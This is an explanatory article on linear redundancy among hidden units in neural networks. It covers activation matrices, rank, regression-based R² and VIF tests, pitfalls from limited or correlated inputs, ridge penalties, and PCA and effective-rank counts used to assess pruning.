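# Linear redundancy among hidden units in neural networks

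## Hidden units, activation matrices and linear dependence

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of many simple computing units, which papers also call neurons, channels or filters. After training, the activations of one unit over a whole dataset sometimes equal a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer, and the unit is then linearly redundant. Engineers look for such units because they can delete them to make the network smaller. Researchers can also use them to study how much of a layer's width the network uses. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) attribute this redundancy to people training networks larger than their task requires, which they tend to do because techniques against overfitting exist.

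### Units and the activation matrix

A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. Each of its units multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its incoming weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function converts the pre-activation into the activation, which the units of the next layer multiply by the unit's outgoing weights. One common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged.

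A layer with input x, weight matrix W and bias vector b produces the activations z = φ(Wx + b), where φ acts on each unit separately. The next layer, with weights V and bias c, first computes Vz + c. It therefore depends on z only through weighted sums, which makes a linear relation among units more useful to an engineer than any other kind.

To study a layer, researchers run n inputs through the network and record the activations of the layer's m units in an n × m activation matrix. Each row holds the whole layer's activations on one input, and each column holds one unit's activations on all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks, uses this layout, while Chau and colleagues use the transpose, with one row per unit. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes the activations geometrically,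 treating a unit as a vector with one coordinate per input and a layer as the space spanned by its units' vectors.

Convolutional layers, common in image networks, need a further convention for how positions enter the activation matrix. Such a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so a single unit (one feature map) yields a grid of activations for each image. With 10,000 images and 256 feature maps of 8 by 8 positions each, the matrix has 640,000 rows and 256 columns if each position is treated as another row for the same feature map, or 10,000 rows and 16,384 columns if each position is treated as a separate unit.

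Studies of redundancy usually treat the positions in a feature map as extra rows. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for this in *Frivolous Units*, a study of how redundancy grows with width. First, a feature map can show the same activity at another position if the image shifts, so its positions resemble repeated observations of one thing. Second, having fewer columns keeps the computation feasible, though they still sampled at most 50,000 positions per feature map. Klabunde and colleagues add that, with this layout, reordering the columns only reorders the feature maps and keeps the spatial pattern within each one intact.

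### Weighted sums, constants and rank

To form a weighted sum of columns, one multiplies each column by a number and adds the results entry by entry. The same multipliers have to serve in every row. Unit j is exactly redundant when there are multipliers α_k and a constant α_0 such that, on every input i,

A_ij = α_0 + Σ_{k≠j} α_k A_ik.

The constant α_0 can be absorbed into the next layer's biases. If a unit in the next layer multiplies unit j's activation by the outgoing weight v, the constant part of that activation contributes v·α_0 on every input, and adding v·α_0 to the receiving unit's bias has exactly the same effect. Grabovsky and Vanchurin (2022), in *Bio-inspired Machine Learning*, write this out for a relation of the form Σ a_k x_k ≈ a_0. When they remove unit 1, the bias b_i of each receiving unit becomes b_i + w_i1·a_0/a_1. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing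 Trained Networks* (2025) uses the same arithmetic in a simpler setting. It removes units whose activations barely vary, substitutes their mean activations, and adds the means' weighted contributions to the next layer's biases.

The exception is at the edges of images, because many convolutional layers surround their input with a border of zeros before applying their weights. The removed feature map contributed nothing from that border, but the enlarged bias includes a contribution from it. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) deletes feature maps that have become constant, then trains the smaller network a little further to repair the resulting error.

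The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. If a unit equals a weighted sum of other units plus a constant, subtracting each column's mean before computing the rank removes the constant. If the matrix with its means subtracted has rank r, then r of the m units are enough to reproduce the whole layer on the dataset, and the other m − r can be removed.

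### An example with three units

Consider a layer that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three ReLU units with zero bias. Unit u1 computes ReLU(x₁), unit u2 computes ReLU(x₂), and unit u3 computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). Four inputs give this activation matrix:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

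In every row, u3 = u1 + 2·u2. Solving for the other units gives u1 = u3 − 2·u2 and u2 = (u3 − u1)/2, so each unit is a weighted sum of the other two and meets the definition of a redundant unit. However, the rank is 2, with or without the means subtracted, so only one unit can be removed. Whichever unit an engineer deletes, neither of the remaining two can be recovered from the other.

Testing the units one at a time therefore finds three redundant units here, while counting over the layer finds one. Both results are correct, because any one of the three units can be removed, but the other two must then stay. The activations don't determine which unit is the redundant one. Casper and colleagues define the non-redundant units as the largest set with linearly independent activations, and treat the rest as redundant. In this layer, any two of the three units form such a set. Grabovsky and Vanchurin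 likewise observe that "any one of the neurons can be removed", though strictly this applies only to units with a nonzero multiplier in the relation. A fourth unit with activations (0, 0, 0, 1) would have a multiplier of zero and would have to stay. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025), which treats redundant units formally, warns that removing a different unit first may lead to a different pruned network.

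A small change in one activation can break an exact linear relation. Changing the last activation of u3 from 2 to 2.1 raises the rank to 3, so no unit is exactly redundant any more. But the best linear prediction of u3 from u1, u2 and a constant misses each entry by only 0.025, and the residual has about 0.12% of u3's variance. For trained networks, redundancy within a tolerance is the useful notion. A unit is redundant within tolerance ε if the residual from its best linear prediction, using the other units and a constant, has at most a fraction ε of the unit's variance, or equivalently if its R² is at least 1 − ε. The altered u3 is redundant within a tolerance of 1% but not 0.1%, so a claim of approximate redundancy means little without a stated tolerance.

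Casper and colleagues allowed 5% of the variance to go unexplained and found similar trends at tolerances up to 15%. Because the tolerance applies to the layer's total variance, a unit that hardly varies can go uncounted even when the other units predict none of its variation.

Units in a linear relation are also less interchangeable when the relation is only approximate. If u1 + 2·u2 − u3 equals some small error instead of zero, solving for u2 halves the error, while solving for u1 or u3 leaves its size unchanged. Grabovsky and Vanchurin therefore favour removing a unit with a large multiplier.

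### Dead, duplicate, prunable and nonlinearly predictable units

Several other kinds of dispensable unit overlap with redundant ones, and papers do not always keep them apart.

*Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) defines a dead unit as one whose activation is zero on every input. Such a unit trivially meets the definition of redundancy, with every multiplier set to zero, and each one lowers the layer's maximum possible rank by one. But a dead unit has no variance to explain, and it gives no information about how the remaining units relate to one another.

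A duplicate has the same activations as another unit, most simply because the two share their incoming weights and bias. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) merges such pairs by adding their outgoing weights. Every duplicate is redundant, but a redundant unit need not resemble any single other unit. In the table above, u1 and u2 together determine u3 completely, but u3 has a correlation of exactly zero with u1 and about 0.71 with u2, so a search for similar pairs would miss the redundancy.

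A unit is prunable if setting it to zero, with no other change, leaves the network's output nearly the same. A unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero is prunable even if no other unit predicts it. A redundant unit may have large outgoing weights, in which case removing it preserves the output only if the other units' weights change to compensate. In some networks, none of the redundant units are prunable. Shah, Olivier and Raj (2020), in *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression*, give the example of two strongly active units with identical outputs. One of them is unnecessary, but a method that removes only weak units would keep both.

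Finally, other units may determine a unit's activation, but only through a nonlinear function. Suppose two units have activations (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) on four inputs, and a third is active exactly when one of the two is active and the other is not, which gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The first two units determine the third exactly, but the best linear prediction from them is the constant one half, which explains none of its variance. The third unit is therefore not linearly redundant. Excluding it from the definition is useful in practice because the next layer receives only weighted sums, so no change to the first two units' outgoing weights can reproduce the third, and another unit would have to compute it.

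That computation can require many hidden units. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues describe data points whose first coordinate always equals the parity of the other N coordinates (whether the number of ones among them is odd or even). A network with one hidden layer needs only one unit to pass on the first coordinate, but their construction for computing the same value from the other coordinates uses 2^N units.

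### Redundancy is relative to a dataset

All these relations except prunability are properties of a table of activations, so they depend on which inputs the table includes. Adding the input (3, −1) to the three-unit example gives activations u1 = 3, u2 = 0 and u3 = 1, but under the old relation u3 would be 3. The rank rises to 3, and none of the units is redundant. The pre-activations still obey the relation, as they would on any input, because the incoming weights of u3 are a weighted sum of those of u1 and u2. The ReLU breaks the relation among the activations by setting the negative pre-activation of u2 to zero.

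Some redundancies hold for every possible input. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) lists zero, constant and proportional units, and describes them as a generic feature of feed-forward networks. Chau and colleagues compared methods that judge units by their weights with methods that judge them by recorded activations. Weight-based methods can give guarantees that are not restricted to particular inputs, but the activation-based methods captured the network's behaviour on typical data much more accurately. Raghu and colleagues use a finite dataset because they want to know how a unit represents data such as natural images, rather than how it responds to random data.

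The number of inputs matters as well as their kind. Rank cannot exceed the number of rows, and subtracting the means lowers this limit by one. A layer of 1,000 units recorded on 500 inputs will therefore show at least 501 removable units, whatever the network has learned. The same limit affects the convolutional layer described earlier if each position counts as a separate unit. With 16,384 columns and 10,000 rows, at least 6,385 columns are removable. Adding inputs can break an exact linear relation but cannot create one. It can create a relation that holds within a tolerance, because a few inputs with very large activations can dominate the variance and hide a poor fit elsewhere.

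How far a relation carries over to new data has to be tested, and some of the evidence is encouraging. In experiments by Chau and colleagues on image benchmarks, replacing units with weighted sums of others mostly caused less error on unseen data than on the data used to find the replacements. Whether a unit appears dead can also depend on the data. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a unit as dead if it stays inactive for one training step of just over a million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), so a unit that responds only to something rarer would be counted as dead. *Aurora* (2026) checked the open-weight language model Rnj-1 on mathematics, code and ordinary text, using thresholds instead of strict zeros, and found that 99.7% of the dead units it identified were dead on every dataset.

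## Testing one unit by regression on the others

To test whether a unit is redundant within a tolerance, a researcher predicts its activations from those of all the other units in its layer and measures how much of their variance the prediction fails to explain. The usual method is least-squares linear regression, which chooses the multipliers and constant that minimize the sum of squared errors.

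### The procedure

1. Divide the inputs into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping all the positions of an image, or all the tokens of a document, on the same side.
2. Run both sets through the network and record an activation matrix for each. Leave out dead units.
3. On the fitting set, regress the chosen unit's column on all the other columns plus a constant, the intercept.
4. Apply the same multipliers and intercept to the held-out inputs, and subtract the predictions from the actual activations to get the residuals.
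5. Divide the sum of squared residuals by the sum of the unit's squared deviations from its mean, both over the held-out inputs. One minus this ratio is the held-out R².

R² is 1 when the other units predict the unit perfectly and 0 when they predict it no better than its mean does. R² can be negative on held-out inputs, because multipliers that matched the inputs used for fitting by chance can predict the held-out ones worse than the mean does.

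Leaving out the intercept can make unrelated units look redundant. Suppose two independent units each have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. Without an intercept, the best linear prediction of one unit is 25/26 times the other, which accounts for 92% of the predicted unit's mean squared activation. With an intercept, R² is 0. This problem arises in practice because ReLU activations are never negative, so every active unit has a positive mean.

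### All the units at once

A single matrix inversion gives all m regressions for a layer of m units. Shah and colleagues derive this by finding the m × m matrix A, with zeros on its diagonal, that minimizes the average squared length of z − Az. Here z is the vector of the layer's activations on one input, with each unit's mean subtracted. The zeros prevent each unit from being used to predict itself. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, whose entry Σ_ij is the average of z_i·z_j over the inputs.

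Row i of A holds the multipliers for predicting unit i and affects only that unit's error, so each row can be solved for separately. Let u be the vector with 1 in position i and the negatives of the multipliers everywhere else. The residual of unit i is then uᵀz, and its variance is uᵀΣu. At the minimum, the derivative of this variance with respect to each entry of u other than the i-th is zero. The gradient is 2Σu, so Σu = c·e_i for some number c, where e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere.

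Multiplying both sides by the inverse covariance matrix P = Σ⁻¹ shows that u is c times column i of P. Since u_i has to equal 1, c must be 1/P_ii. This gives the multipliers and the residual variance:

- The multiplier of unit j in the prediction of unit i is −P_ij/P_ii.
- The residual variance of unit i is uᵀΣu = c = 1/P_ii.

If D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/P_ii, the solution for the whole layer is A = I − D·P. Shah and colleagues give a different final formula, A = S⁻¹D, where S is their counterpart of Σ. But S⁻¹D has ones on its diagonal, which violates their own constraint, and is the transpose of I − A for the correct A. Their solution for a single row, a line earlier, is correct. The error may not have affected their experiments, because they found A by gradient descent, which they describe as simpler and faster than inverting the matrix. Their S also averages products of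 raw activations, so their regression has no intercept. Using the covariance matrix instead adds one.

The formula also saves work in the held-out test. The researcher computes D·P once on the fitting set, then subtracts the fitting-set means from each held-out activation vector and multiplies the centered vector by D·P. Each product contains one residual for every unit in the layer.

Dividing the residual variance by the unit's variance σ_i² gives 1 − R² on the fitting set. The reciprocal, σ_i²·P_ii = 1/(1 − R²), is the variance inflation factor (VIF), a standard quantity in statistics. Carter (2026), in *Parameterising Gaussian Graphical Models*, describes it as the factor by which a variable's variance grows when one stops conditioning on the other variables. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, prove that the VIFs are the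 diagonal entries of the inverse correlation matrix. A unit with no linear relation to the others has a VIF of 1, and the VIF grows without limit as a unit approaches exact redundancy. The common warning threshold of 10 corresponds to an R² of 0.9, and a tolerance of 5% corresponds to a VIF of 20.

Carter points out that P_ii mixes a variable's scale with its dependence on the others. Doubling a unit's activations divides P_ii by four but leaves the VIF unchanged. This distinction is important in pruning, which aims to lose as little as possible, so the size of the residual matters more than R². *Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues, 2024) scores the units of image and language networks by 1/P_ii, computed without subtracting the means, times a measure of how sensitive the rest of the network is to the unit. A unit can score low because the others predict it or because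 it is only weakly active, so a low score is a reasonable ground for deleting a unit but not evidence of redundancy. The same is true of a low prediction error, which Shah and colleagues use to choose the units they remove.

### A worked example

In a three-unit example, u1 and u2 are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The third unit is u3 = u1 + u2 + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1 and is uncorrelated with u1 and u2. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2.1). Its inverse P has rows (11, 10, −10), (10, 11, −10) and (−10, −10, 10).

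| Unit | Variance | P_ii | Residual variance | VIF | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 11 | 0.091 | 11 | 0.909 |
| u2 | 1 | 11 | 0.091 | 11 | 0.909 |
| u3 | 2.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 21 | 0.952 |

The third row of P gives multipliers of 10/10 = 1 for both u1 and u2, so the regression predicts u3 as u1 + u2, the sum from which it was built, and the residual is the noise. The first row gives the prediction 0.909·u3 − 0.909·u2 for u1. The multipliers are slightly below 1 in size because u3 − u2 equals u1 plus the noise, and shrinking this difference a little reduces the error. The formula that Shah and colleagues print would give u1 + 0.909·u2 − u3, which uses u1 to predict itself.

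At a tolerance of 5%, only u3 is redundant, while at 10% all three units are. In the earlier three-unit example, the relation was exact, so every unit in the relation was redundant at any tolerance. Here, noise leaves each unit with a residual of about the same size, which is a smaller share of the variance for u3 because u3 has the largest variance.

Deleting one unit changes the results for the others. In that example, the R² of u1 drops from 0.909 to 0 without u3. Offergeld and colleagues therefore use the one-unit scores only to order the units, then regress each unit on those ahead of it.

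### What pairwise correlation misses

A simpler approach is to look for pairs of units with highly correlated activations. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) does this for language models. It records each unit's activation on every word, computes the correlation between each pair of units, and clusters units whose correlations are high in absolute value, on the reasoning that such units encode very similar information.

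A high correlation is enough to establish redundancy. A unit's R² from all the others is at least the square of its correlation with any one of them, so a single correlation of 0.975 guarantees an R² of at least 0.95. But a unit can be redundant even if all its correlations are low, and the difference between R² and the squared correlations can be much larger than in the earlier three-unit example. Suppose a unit is the sum of 100 independent units of equal variance. Its variance is 100 times that of each, so its correlation with each is 1/√100 = 0.1. Each alone explains 1% of its variance, but together they explain all of it. Each of the 100 units also equals the sum minus the other 99, so all 101 units have an R² of 1 even though no correlation in the layer exceeds 0.1.

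Adding up the squared correlations works for the sum of 100 units because those units are uncorrelated with one another, but it does not fix the method in general. In the worked example, u1 has a correlation of 0 with u2 and 0.69 with u3, so the squares add up to 0.48, but the R² of u1 is 0.909. u2 still helps to predict u1 because it cancels the part of u3 that comes from u2. Only a joint regression can detect such combinations.

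### Too few inputs

A regression with thousands of predictors will fit part of any unit's variance by chance. Suppose the p other units have no relation to the tested unit and the n inputs are independent. Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that with normally distributed errors, the R² on the inputs used for fitting follows a Beta distribution. Its mean is p/(n − 1), which is 0.14 for 4,096 predictors and 30,000 inputs, so a layer of unrelated units would seem to explain 14% of one another's variance.

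Chance fitting also raises the R² of units that are truly related to the others, because it multiplies the unexplained share of the variance by about 1 − p/(n − 1). The table applies this formula to 4,096 predictors.

| Independent inputs | Expected R² of an unrelated unit | True R² that would appear as 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.723 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.915 |
| 30,000 | 0.14 | 0.942 |
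| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.948 |

With 30,000 inputs, the bias hardly changes which units pass a 5% tolerance, but it matters a lot for moderately predictable units, where a measured R² of 0.30 would correspond to a true value of only about 0.19. With 5,000 inputs, even the 5% tolerance is unreliable, because units whose true unexplained share of variance is 28% would appear to have 5% and pass.

The inverse covariance matrix has the same bias. Carter gives the expected value of the sample P_ii, for independent and normally distributed data, as n/(n − m − 1) times the true value, where m is the number of variables. For a layer of 4,096 units, P_ii is on average 16% too large with 30,000 inputs and 5.5 times too large with 5,000. Random variation is small in comparison, with a standard deviation, by Carter's variance formula, of about 1% of the average in the larger sample and 5% in the smaller.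 A researcher can therefore remove most of the bias by multiplying P_ii by (n − m − 1)/n, if the inputs are independent. The inverse does not exist when there are fewer inputs than units.

Held-out inputs are a safer remedy because they don't rely on a formula for the bias. Ding explains the bias through the leverage of each input, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly that input pulls the regression towards itself. The average leverage is the number of fitted coefficients divided by n, here 4,097/30,000 or about 0.137. If the true residual variance is 1, an input with leverage h has a residual variance of 1 − h when the regression includes it and 1/(1 − h) when it does not. At the average leverage, these are about 0.86 and 1.16. For a unit unrelated to the others, the R² is therefore about 0.14 on the fitting inputs and −0.16 on left-out inputs, while the true value is 0.

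Held-out R² is also biased, but downward. In this example, a unit with a true R² of 0.95 would score about 0.942 and just miss a 5% tolerance. When claiming redundancy, it is better to underestimate R² than to overestimate it, and fitting on more inputs reduces the error.

Ding also proves that an input's left-out residual equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the input's leverage. A single regression therefore gives the error on each input as if that input had been left out of the fit. These errors reliably estimate the error on new inputs only if the inputs are independent of one another, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels or tokens.

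### Inputs that are not independent

Casper and colleagues treat image positions as extra rows, and Offergeld and colleagues treat token positions as samples. Both approaches produce many rows, but neighbouring rows overlap in content. Adjacent positions in an image network respond to overlapping patches of the image, and adjacent tokens in a language model share almost all of their preceding text.

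The formula can greatly underestimate the chance R² when each position counts as a separate row. Suppose a researcher records a layer of 256 feature maps, each with 64 positions, on 500 images. The matrix has 32,000 rows, so the formula gives a chance R² of 255/31,999, or 0.008. If all the positions within each image had identical activations, the matrix would hold only 500 distinct rows, each repeated 64 times. Repeating rows this way changes neither the multipliers nor R², so the real chance level would be 255/499, or 0.51. For actual feature maps, the chance level lies between these two figures, depending on how quickly activations change from one position to the next.

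Holding out rows at random does not help. In the extreme case, nearly every held-out row would have exact copies in the fitting set, and the held-out R² of an unrelated unit would also be 0.51. The procedure above therefore divides the data by image or document rather than by row.

A shuffled control measures the chance level of R² directly. The researcher randomly shuffles the tested unit's column, which breaks its relation to the other units, and runs the regression again. Repeating this many times shows how high R² can get by chance. If the unit is redundant, its real R² should be well above the shuffled values.

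The result depends on how the rows are shuffled, though. Shuffling them individually gives an average R² on the fitting inputs of exactly p/(n − 1) for any distribution of activations, as long as no predictor is a weighted sum of the others. Like the formula, this control fails to account for overlapping rows, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring entries in the tested column. Shuffling whole images or documents preserves that similarity and would give the correct level of 0.51 in the extreme case above.

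Moving whole images also preserves any effect of position. If many units respond differently at the border of every image, they will partly predict one another even after the shuffle. A high R² in the control can therefore reflect this shared pattern as well as chance. The pattern is a real linear relation on that dataset, but it does not depend on the images' content, so the researcher has to decide whether to count it as redundancy.

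### Near-singular covariance and ridge penalties

Even with plenty of independent inputs, the inverse covariance matrix causes problems when a layer contains the relations that the test is meant to find. The reason lies in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvector is a list of m multipliers whose squares add up to 1, and together the eigenvectors define m uncorrelated weighted sums of the units. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the k-th sum. If λ_k is close to zero, the k-th sum barely varies, and the units with nonzero multipliers in it are nearly linearly dependent.

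P_ii is the sum over k of v_ik²/λ_k, where v_ik is the multiplier of unit i in the k-th eigenvector and λ_k is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Grabovsky and Vanchurin define a unit's "efficiency" as how poorly a linear function of all the other units approximates it. Their definition uses the same two quantities, and efficiency is low if the unit has a large multiplier in an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue. They also look for a criterion whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of units, since calculating eigenvectors takes a lot of computation in wide layers.

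If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the sum divides by zero and the inverse does not exist. A single pair of duplicate units makes the formula unusable for the whole layer, including units unrelated to the pair. Least squares still works for one unit at a time and gives a definite R², but the multipliers are no longer unique. If u1 has an exact duplicate u1′ and u3 = u1 + u2, then u3 also equals 1,000·u1 − 999·u1′ + u2. The two predictions agree on the dataset, but if the duplicates differ by 0.01 on a new input, the second is off by about 10.

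Sharma and colleagues show this in real data, though not in neural networks. One of their datasets uses 81 features, many of them closely related, to predict the temperature below which a material superconducts. One feature, the weighted mean of the atomic radius, had a VIF of around 10,000. They fitted the regression to 500 random resamplings with ten inputs per feature, and found that the multipliers typically varied between resamplings by at least their average size.

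With 200 inputs per feature, the multipliers became reproducible and the predictions were almost as accurate on new data, with an R² of 0.738 on the fitting set and 0.735 on the test set. But the multipliers were still not meaningful, because the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass had multipliers of opposite sign even though they carry almost the same information.

R² remains valid for a redundancy test even when the multipliers are unstable. The instability comes from redundancy among the predictors, whether or not those predictors explain the tested unit. But it undermines any claim that particular units carry the tested unit's information, and it can cause problems for an engineer who wants to write the multipliers into the next layer's weights.

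The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared multipliers. This adds a small number α to every diagonal entry of the predictors' correlation matrix before inverting it, so no eigenvalue can be smaller than α. Sharma and colleagues generalise the VIF to ridge regression, as a measure of how unstable the multipliers are, and prove that it cannot exceed 1/(4α). A penalty of 0.025 therefore keeps it at or below 10. On several datasets, the largest VIF stayed close to this bound over a wide range of penalties. However, the pattern of multipliers kept changing with α even where the quality of the predictions did not, so ridge regression stabilises the multipliers but does not identify a correct set.

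Offergeld and colleagues likewise suggest adding a small λ to the diagonal when inactive or duplicated units make their matrix singular. 1/P_ii then equals the residual variance plus λ × (1 + the sum of the squared multipliers). Take the worked example without its noise, so that u3 is exactly u1 + u2, and add λ = 0.01. For u3, 1/P_ii is then 0.030, which would give an R² of 0.985. Calculating R² directly from the residuals, using the ridge multipliers of 0.990 for each of u1 and u2, gives 0.9999. A researcher who uses a penalty should therefore calculate R² from residuals, preferably on held-out inputs, and can choose the penalty that maximizes held-out R².

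### How few other units suffice

R² is 1 both for a unit that has a duplicate and for a unit that is the sum of 100 others. To separate these cases, a researcher can limit the regression to k predictors and record the best R² for each k. R² reaches 1 with a single predictor for the duplicate, but for the sum of 100 independent units it rises by only 0.01 with each predictor and reaches 1 at k = 100.

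A wide layer has too many possible sets of predictors to try them all. For one unit in a layer of 4,096, there are nearly 10¹⁶ possible sets of five. Forward selection needs less computation. It starts with the best single predictor and keeps adding whichever unit raises R² most. For u1 in the noisy example, it would pick u3 first, for an R² of 0.48, and then u2, for 0.909, even though u2 alone predicts nothing. Forward selection can miss two units that are useful only as a pair, because adding either one without the other doesn't raise R².

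Another option is the lasso, which penalises the sum of the multipliers' absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero. A larger penalty leaves fewer predictors. The lasso also shrinks the remaining multipliers, so a researcher usually refits them by ordinary least squares. Offergeld and colleagues cite a 2017 pruning method by He, Zhang and Sun that selects units with the lasso and then approximates the removed ones by least squares.

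Searching for the best five units out of thousands tends to produce a higher R² by chance than fitting five fixed units, so the p/(n − 1) formula with p = 5 would badly understate the chance R². Measuring R² on held-out inputs, or comparing it with a shuffled control that repeats the whole search, avoids this problem. The selected units also need cautious interpretation, because a tiny difference in the data can decide which of two near-duplicates the search picks.

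*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a ridge regression that predicts all W units of a wide layer from a chunk of w units, rather than one unit from all the others. The penalty of 10⁻⁸ keeps the computation numerically stable but is far too small to prevent overfitting. The score is the average of the units' R² values, weighted by their variances, so it can be high even when many low-variance units are predicted poorly. It also includes the chunk's own units, which the regression reproduces almost perfectly. If all units had equal variance, a chunk of half the units would score about 0.5 even if no unit were redundant.

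The same method also uses the correlations between the residuals of different units to check what the chunk misses. If two residuals are strongly correlated, the two units share a signal that the chunk lacks, and adding one of them to the chunk would improve the prediction of the other. Adding a unit would do little to improve the predictions of the others if its residual is uncorrelated with theirs.

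## Counting the redundant units in a layer

More units usually pass the single-unit test than an engineer can remove at once. In the three-unit example, all three units pass, but the engineer can remove only one. In a layer of 100 independent units plus one equal to their sum, all 101 pass, but the engineer can remove only one. In a layer of 50 duplicate pairs, all 100 units pass, and the engineer can remove 50.

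The overcount arises because each regression tests one unit with all the others still in the layer. Deleting a unit removes a linear relation, and the other units in that relation may then no longer be redundant.

When dependence is exact, the number of redundant units is the layer's width m minus the rank r of the mean-centered activation matrix. Removing more than m − r units would leave fewer than r columns, whose weighted sums cannot reproduce a matrix of rank r. The number of units that pass the single-unit test equals m − r only if every redundant unit is constant over the dataset. Any other linear relation involves at least two varying units, all of which pass the test, so the count exceeds m − r.

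### Why measured matrices have full rank

Width minus rank is almost always zero for a trained network, because recorded activations rarely satisfy exact linear relations. Two units with nearly the same weights differ slightly on some inputs, and any difference that the other units cannot reproduce as a linear combination raises the rank. A layer of 256 units could consist of 128 near-duplicate pairs, with the two units in each pair differing by a tenth of a percent, and still have rank 256.

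Rounding has a similar effect even where a relation is exact. Software computes the rank from the matrix's singular values. For a matrix with its means subtracted, these are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, multiplied by the square root of the number of rows. According to the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, a column exactly equal to a weighted sum of others does not generally produce a singular value of exactly zero. NumPy therefore counts a singular value as zero if it is below a cutoff equal to the largest singular value times the larger matrix dimension times the rounding precision of the number format.

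An earlier version of this cutoff left out the matrix dimensions and was too low. In *Matrix rank default tolerance*, a message to the library's developers, Brett (2012) generated random matrices with 40 rows and 10 columns and replaced the first column of each with the sum of the second and third. The software still reported a full rank of 10 in about 8% of cases.

The current cutoff depends heavily on the number format. For an activation matrix with 50,000 rows and 256 columns, it is about 0.6% of the largest singular value in single precision (32 bits per number) and about a billionth of a percent in double precision (64 bits). The same activations can therefore have different computed ranks in the two formats.

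Both cutoffs are meant only to allow for rounding error. NumPy's documentation recommends choosing a tolerance to suit the intended use of the matrix. An engineer who can accept a few percent of error in a layer's activations needs a far looser tolerance than either cutoff.

### The PCA count

Researchers were looking for a way to count redundant hidden units by the early 1990s. Weigend and Rumelhart studied the effective dimension of the space of hidden units in 1991, and Weigend revisited the subject in connection with overfitting in *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (1993).

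To allow for a tolerance, Casper and colleagues replace the rank with a count based on principal component analysis (PCA). The calculation for one layer has four steps:

1. Subtract each unit's mean and compute the covariance matrix.
2. Compute its eigenvalues and sort them from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_m. Each is the variance along one direction, or component, and together they add up to the sum of the units' variances.
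3. Find the smallest k for which the remaining eigenvalues, λ_{k+1} to λ_m, make up at most 5% of the total.
4. Count m − k units as redundant.

The first k principal components leave as little variance unexplained as any k directions can. If the tolerance is zero, k equals the rank, so the method gives the number of redundant units as the layer's width minus the rank.

For convolutional layers, where positions serve as extra rows, Casper and colleagues drew three independent samples of at most 50,000 positions per feature map from across the test set, and found negligible variance between the results. The cap also reduces the overlap between rows by limiting how many positions come from each image. The average is at most one per image for ImageNet, where they used the 50,000 validation images, and at most five for CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images.

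The published figures come from networks ranging from a quarter of the standard width to four times the standard width. Each layer's redundant count is divided by that layer's width in the widest network, rather than by its own width. The results are then averaged over layers, with each layer weighted equally regardless of size. A network of standard width therefore cannot score above 0.25, even if nearly all its units are redundant.

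The 5% tolerance has no special justification. Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial for psychologists, *Effective Dimensionality*, calls rules that keep enough components for 80% or 90% of the variance simple and often arbitrary. Casper and colleagues report similar trends at several tolerances, which makes a comparison between networks more credible but does not show that any one count is correct.

### Two measures without a threshold

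The participation ratio replaces the cutoff with a smooth count of the eigenvalues:

PR = (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that one more tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but hardly changes the ratio, which never exceeds the rank.

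The participation ratio can also be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because Σλ_k is the sum of the units' variances and Σλ_k² is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. If every unit has variance 1, the ratio is m / (1 + (m − 1)·q), where q is the average squared correlation over pairs of different units.

The entropy-based effective rank first divides each eigenvalue by the total, giving shares p_k = λ_k/Σλ that add up to 1, and then computes

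erank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

The sum in the exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is largest when all shares are equal. The effective rank is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance, and equals the rank if all nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

Papers use the name "effective rank" for more than one formula. Del Giudice computes the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance or correlation matrix, while Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, compute them from a matrix's singular values. The two versions give the same result when that matrix is the covariance matrix, because its singular values are its eigenvalues. When it is the activation matrix with its means subtracted, Roy and Vetterli's shares are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, which makes them more even and the result higher.

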